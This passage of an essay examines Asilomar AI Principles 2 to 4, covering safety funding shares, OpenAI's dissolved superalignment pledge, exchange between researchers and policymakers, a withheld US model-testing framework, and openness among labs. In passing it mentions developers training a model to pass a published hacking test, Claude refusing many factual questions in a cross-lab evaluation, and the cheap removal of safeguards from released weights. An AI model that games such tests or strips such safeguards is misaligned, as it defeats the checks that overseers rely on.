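This reply is much stronger for some of the sample questions than for others. Work on robustness often requires access to the model itself, whereas a lawyer can study liability without it. Economists can use public employment statistics but would learn more from companies' records of how customers use AI. The reply is also a better argument for doing research inside companies than for letting companies control that research. Musk had business interests in AI when he paid for the FLI grants, but a review panel assessed the proposals, and one of the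 grants produced Boddington's criticism of FLI's principles.

### Putting a number on the principle

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, supplied two of the details missing from Principle 2. It called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A company with a $9 billion AI research and development budget would need to spend at least $3 billion to comply. The press release, in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, refers to a third of "their budgets" rather than their AI research and development budgets, which for a large company would be a far bigger sum.

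The authors chose the one-third share to change priorities, not because they had calculated what safety would cost. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. Jan Brauner, a co-author, said in a University of Oxford statement that the field was pushing capabilities further "with safety and ethics as an afterthought". A fixed share would make neglect easier to detect, but it would also give companies a stronger motive to relabel other work as safety research. For example, work that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also helps sell it.

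In July 2023, OpenAI made a measurable pledge to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI much smarter than people. The pledged amount would stay the same as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023, it pledged 20, which would be only 5% of a later stock of 400.

In May 2024, less than a year after the team began, its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI had specified the amount and period of its promise, but no outside body had the power to check or enforce it.

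Total spending on safety research is hard to establish because companies rarely publish what their safety teams cost, so only a partial comparison with overall AI investment is possible. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put worldwide corporate investment in AI at $252.3 billion in 2024, counting private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research, over thirty times its contribution to FLI's first round. The $40 million equals about 16 cents for every $1,000 of corporate investment in 2024.

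That figure covers only one funder's call for proposals, so the true ratio is higher. If all other safety research cost 24 times as much, the total would be $1 billion, or about $4 for every $1,000 invested. Neither ratio is directly comparable to the proposed one-third, which is a share of research budgets, because the $252.3 billion includes the price of buying whole companies. The $252.3 billion does fit the wording of Principle 2, which refers to "investments in AI".

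Most of these figures concern technical safety, which covers the first sample question and part of the fourth. A full account of Principle 2 would also include spending on the economics of automation and on legal reform, but much of that is in the general budgets of universities and ministries, where nobody labels it as AI research. OpenAI's pledge would have done little for either subject even if the company had kept it, because it offered computing power rather than money for economists' and lawyers' salaries.

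## Principles 3 and 4: exchange with policymakers, and cooperation among researchers

Research on AI law or employment changes little unless lawmakers hear about it. Principle 3 therefore calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policymakers, though it doesn't define either adjective.

The form of exchange affects how much power researchers and policymakers each have. A researcher who advises a minister in private chooses what to mention, and the public may never learn of it. A researcher who testifies to a legislative committee speaks on the record and may have to answer hostile questions. Sharing evidence, such as test results or accident reports, lets officials form their own view, but companies hold much of this evidence and may withhold it unless a law requires them to share it.

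Bartosch and colleagues object that the principle treats policymakers as one party among equals. They argue that in a democracy, legislatures and governments rank above groups of scientists or industry representatives. In their view, elected bodies set the aims, and the state must be able to punish anyone who breaks the rules, working with other states when the matter crosses borders. Blue and Hogan object to the assumption of harmony, writing that "cooperation is not inherently healthy", because conflict also shapes policy. They also doubt that policymakers should be expected to go along with the interests of industry.

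Both objections go beyond the text. Exchange does not require equal authority; a court hears expert witnesses without giving them a vote on the verdict. Blue and Hogan attribute a culture of cooperation to both Principles 3 and 4, but only Principle 4 mentions one, among researchers and developers. Even a bad-tempered hearing could satisfy Principle 3. Still, a company that faces a fine could complain that the regulator is not being "constructive", and nothing in the principle answers that complaint. The principle would be stronger if it included the VDW's point that elected bodies decide once the exchange is over.

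### The case for organised expert advice

Legislators cannot settle some questions by voting. For example, the Biden administration's executive order on AI required developers to report safety tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but researchers still disagree about whether computing power is a good sign of danger. Suppose such a threshold covers 20 models, of which 5 are dangerous, and misses another 3 dangerous ones. Researchers can try to estimate these numbers, but whether to catch the other 3 by imposing costly tests on the makers of 100 harmless models is a political choice.

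Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the field has many ways to produce evidence, and a good summary of it in an international report by 96 experts, but no established way to work out what researchers agree on. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, to take on this job.

The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, who argue until they reach reasoned agreement instead of voting. Where they cannot agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to a scale of likelihood, and the panel publishes dissenting comments. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. The IPCC aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, which leaves the decision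 to policymakers, as Bartosch and colleagues want.

This is almost the reverse of the 90% vote at Asilomar. FLI's account leaves out the results of that vote, so a legislator who reads the list cannot tell which principles only just passed or what the dissenters would have preferred.

Bommasani proposes trials that need few resources, including a standing working group, a track for papers on policy, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The surveys look the most useful, since they would show how divided the field is even if no consensus followed.

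Two problems would remain. Bommasani acknowledges that the search for consensus may have led the IPCC to play down extreme outcomes, and AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. NeurIPS also depends heavily on the AI industry for money. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this dependence in much the same way as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review, but replacing one reviewer is easier than replacing a large part of the field.

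Companies can also cause delay by demanding consensus. Tobacco firms pointed to inconclusive studies for decades to hold off regulation, and an AI company could likewise ask legislators to wait until researchers agree.

### The principles in California and Vermont

In 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced a resolution, ACR 215, to express the legislature's support for all 23 Asilomar principles. Kiley told the news site Techwire that the principles call for dialogue with legislators and that the resolution was "a way to begin that dialogue" (Nick-Kearney, *Kiley*).

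LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) records that the Senate passed the resolution 39 to 0 on 30 August, and the state entered it in its statutes on 7 September. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) announced the endorsement the day after the vote and called the principles "the most widely adopted effort of their kind".

A nearly identical resolution, ACR 96, failed in 2023. According to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), the Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August, and nine days later the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee, where it died. California's legislature has therefore endorsed the principles only once. Nobody voted against the second resolution, so its failure is little evidence of what senators thought of it.

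Neither resolution was binding, and there is little sign that the second involved dialogue. The Assembly handled it on the consent calendar, which is for undisputed measures. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023) lists no organisation in support or opposition. It also describes the principles as intended to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits and to encourage uses of AI that benefit the environment. None of the 23 principles mentions profits or the environment, which anyone who had helped draft them could have pointed out to the committee.

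Vermont's legislature came closer to what Principle 3 describes. On 28 April 2021, one of its committees heard from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI. The legislature's list of documents for that day includes Aguirre's written testimony, FLI's comments on two AI bills (H.410 and H.263), and a copy of the principles. Aguirre was therefore commenting on legislation that the committee could still change. Other witnesses supplied material on privacy and the harms of automated decisions.

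The committee later combined the two bills. *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*, a press release from the Vermont advocacy group VPIRG, reports that the House unanimously passed the combined bill, which would have created a commission to study and monitor the state's use of AI. The law that the governor signed in 2022 instead created an AI division in the state's technology agency and an advisory council.

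It is unclear how much Aguirre contributed. The bill's lead sponsor said the bill addressed many recommendations of a state task force that finished its work in 2020, before the testimony.

### A testing framework that the public cannot read

In 2026 the US government set up an exchange with AI companies that outsiders cannot examine. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, October 2026). The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

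*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains why the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. It argues that officials are now choosing which companies can release products, without oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

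Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that in its refusal, dated 30 October, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework. It withheld the framework under exemptions for classified material, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal communications.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. If the government published exactly how it tests a model's ability to hack, a developer could train the model to pass. That reason applies much less to the framework's legal basis and the names of its "trusted partners", which Protect Democracy also requested.

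Principle 3 refers to AI researchers in general, and those outside the framework cannot correct mistakes in a document they haven't seen, however good the exchange between the companies and the officials may be. The case also shows that the remedy the VDW authors wanted, a government placing itself above the companies, works only if it is public. Otherwise, voters may be unable to tell what aims the government has set or whether the arrangement is really voluntary.

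### Principle 4: cooperation on safety or on everything

Principle 4 concerns how researchers deal with one another. *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, the Future of Life Institute's article on the principle, acknowledges that the principle's wording does not separate cooperation on safety from cooperation on development.

If two companies share a way to stop chatbots from explaining how to make a bomb, both products become safer and neither company loses much. But if they share a way to train models at half the cost, one of them gives up a lead and both can build more powerful AI sooner. Competition law may also restrict what rivals can agree on. Since Principle 5, on avoiding races, already covers cooperation on safety standards, the drafters probably meant Principle 4 to be broader. Lin, however, told Conn that race avoidance belonged under research culture.

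Everyone FLI interviewed for the article agreed with the principle, and their doubts were about carrying it out. Greene supported it because he wanted people to commit to good norms and institutions "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise". A norm is easy to adopt while nobody gains by breaking it, and some people will keep to it later out of habit or fear of disapproval. By 2017 it was already rather late for this, because Google had bought DeepMind three years earlier and large companies were competing for researchers.

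Craw expected the principle to work better in universities than in companies, which need a competitive advantage. Susan Schneider, a philosopher then at the University of Connecticut, worried that some organisations, including governments, would not follow it. She suggested that regulators could deal with domestic organisations that resisted, though they could do little about a foreign government.

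Lin's difficulty was that "there is no AI community", only a mix of programmers, roboticists, data scientists and others. In the longer interview with Conn, Lin pointed out that AI has no required training or licence, which makes a professional code hard to impose. A programmer who breaks such a code can't lose the right to practise, as a doctor can. Havens loved the sentiment but wanted the principle to add a sentence giving people a next step.

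Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was more hopeful and thought the field already had "quite remarkable norms". He pointed to its conferences, joint projects between companies and universities, and bloggers who called out bad practice. He also praised industry laboratories for publishing openly, which he thought was becoming a norm that put pressure on more secretive companies. He added that skilled researchers could demand openness from their employers because they were scarce.

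### Employees who put openness first

Bartosch and colleagues think employees have much less power than that. They consider a culture of trust realistic only between individuals, because few institutions, mainly public ones, pay researchers to cooperate in that spirit. Elsewhere, employers reward cooperation only as far as it serves the institution. When openness conflicts with profit or national security, researchers who follow Principle 4 must be prepared to lose their jobs or status, or even go to prison.

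Both accounts can be true of different people. A famous researcher with three job offers can insist on publishing, while a junior engineer whose visa depends on the job probably can't. Even well-paid staff can have a lot to lose. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the report.

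California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, removes part of this risk. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

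This answers the VDW on the most serious cases, because a dangerous project may break no existing law. However, the protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't extend to everything Principle 4 would encourage. An engineer on a safety team is protected when telling the attorney general that a model can help to design a biological weapon, but if the same engineer describes an unpublished training method to a friend at a rival laboratory, the employer can still dismiss the engineer and probably sue. A state law also cannot protect people who disclose federal secrets, so they still risk prison.

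SB 53 protects people who give warnings, which is narrower than the general openness Principle 4 calls for. The gap is partly deliberate, since a company that could not keep any secrets would have less reason to pay for research.

### Openness and misuse

The VDW paper raises another difficulty, which good employers cannot remove. Researchers should discuss the consequences of their work openly and early, but disclosing the underlying algorithms makes misuse easier. In support, the paper cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report whose 26 authors included Avin. He had praised open publication a year earlier, but the report recommended assessing the risks of some research before publishing it.

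Bill Hibbard, who had written on AI safety and attended FLI's 2015 conference but was not invited to Asilomar, wanted far more openness. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) explains that he refused to sign the list because it had no principle requiring such transparency for advanced AI. He argued that advanced AI will influence people in ways too subtle for them to notice, so the public will know what AI is doing to them only if the purpose and means of every advanced system are disclosed to everyone. Otherwise, he argued, people have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles reasonably. Principle 4 would not have satisfied him, because it calls for transparency among researchers and developers rather than to the public.

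Hibbard answered the objection about misuse by arguing that respectable organisations also hide bad conduct in secret software, as Volkswagen did to cheat in emissions tests. He thought algorithms give criminals only a small advantage, because AI systems mainly need data. He added that governments could detect secret projects by the electricity, processors and network capacity they use, and by the interactions they rely on to gather data.

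The part about algorithms is outdated. A developer can now publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which contain what the model learned from its data. Publication is irreversible, and anyone who downloads the weights can skip the expensive training that Hibbard expected governments to detect, and can often remove the safeguards cheaply.

His demand about purpose is much easier to defend. If Volkswagen had disclosed that its software recognised an emissions test, regulators would have learned of the fraud and hardly anyone would have gained a dangerous ability. The same applies to an AI company that reveals what it has trained a chatbot to promote. The risk of misuse justifies keeping some methods and weights secret, but it is a weak reason to hide what a system is for.

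### Publication, testing and credit since 2017

The growing openness of industry, Avin's best evidence, has not lasted. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size, training data and training method. The company gave competition and safety as its reasons, but outsiders could not tell how much each had counted. The same problem arises whenever a company cites the danger of misuse to justify a secret that also protects its profits.

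The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other institutions, scores AI developers out of 100 for what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition the average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall may come from new questions and newly covered companies. The index measures public disclosure, so a company could score badly and still share a good deal with other researchers in private.

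Rival laboratories have cooperated in ways that Avin might have welcomed. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's general models more likely than its own to help with simulated misuse, but judged OpenAI's reasoning models at least as well aligned as Claude. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

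After the tests but before the results were published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. According to Wired, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products, but said it would continue to allow access for safety testing. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic's decision distinguished between cooperation on safety and cooperation on development, which Principle 4 does not do.

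A dispute over mathematics in September 2026 damaged trust more directly. OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science reported the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had done on the problem.

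OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, also reports that OpenAI denies any ties to other research. Washenko (2026), in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, calls the question of credit "murky".

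A computer has checked the proof, so it is correct regardless of who deserves the credit. Checking the two accounts is harder because it would require OpenAI's internal records of what its staff had heard and what its model was trained on. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, mathematicians now have a reason not to enter unpublished ideas into a competitor's tool.
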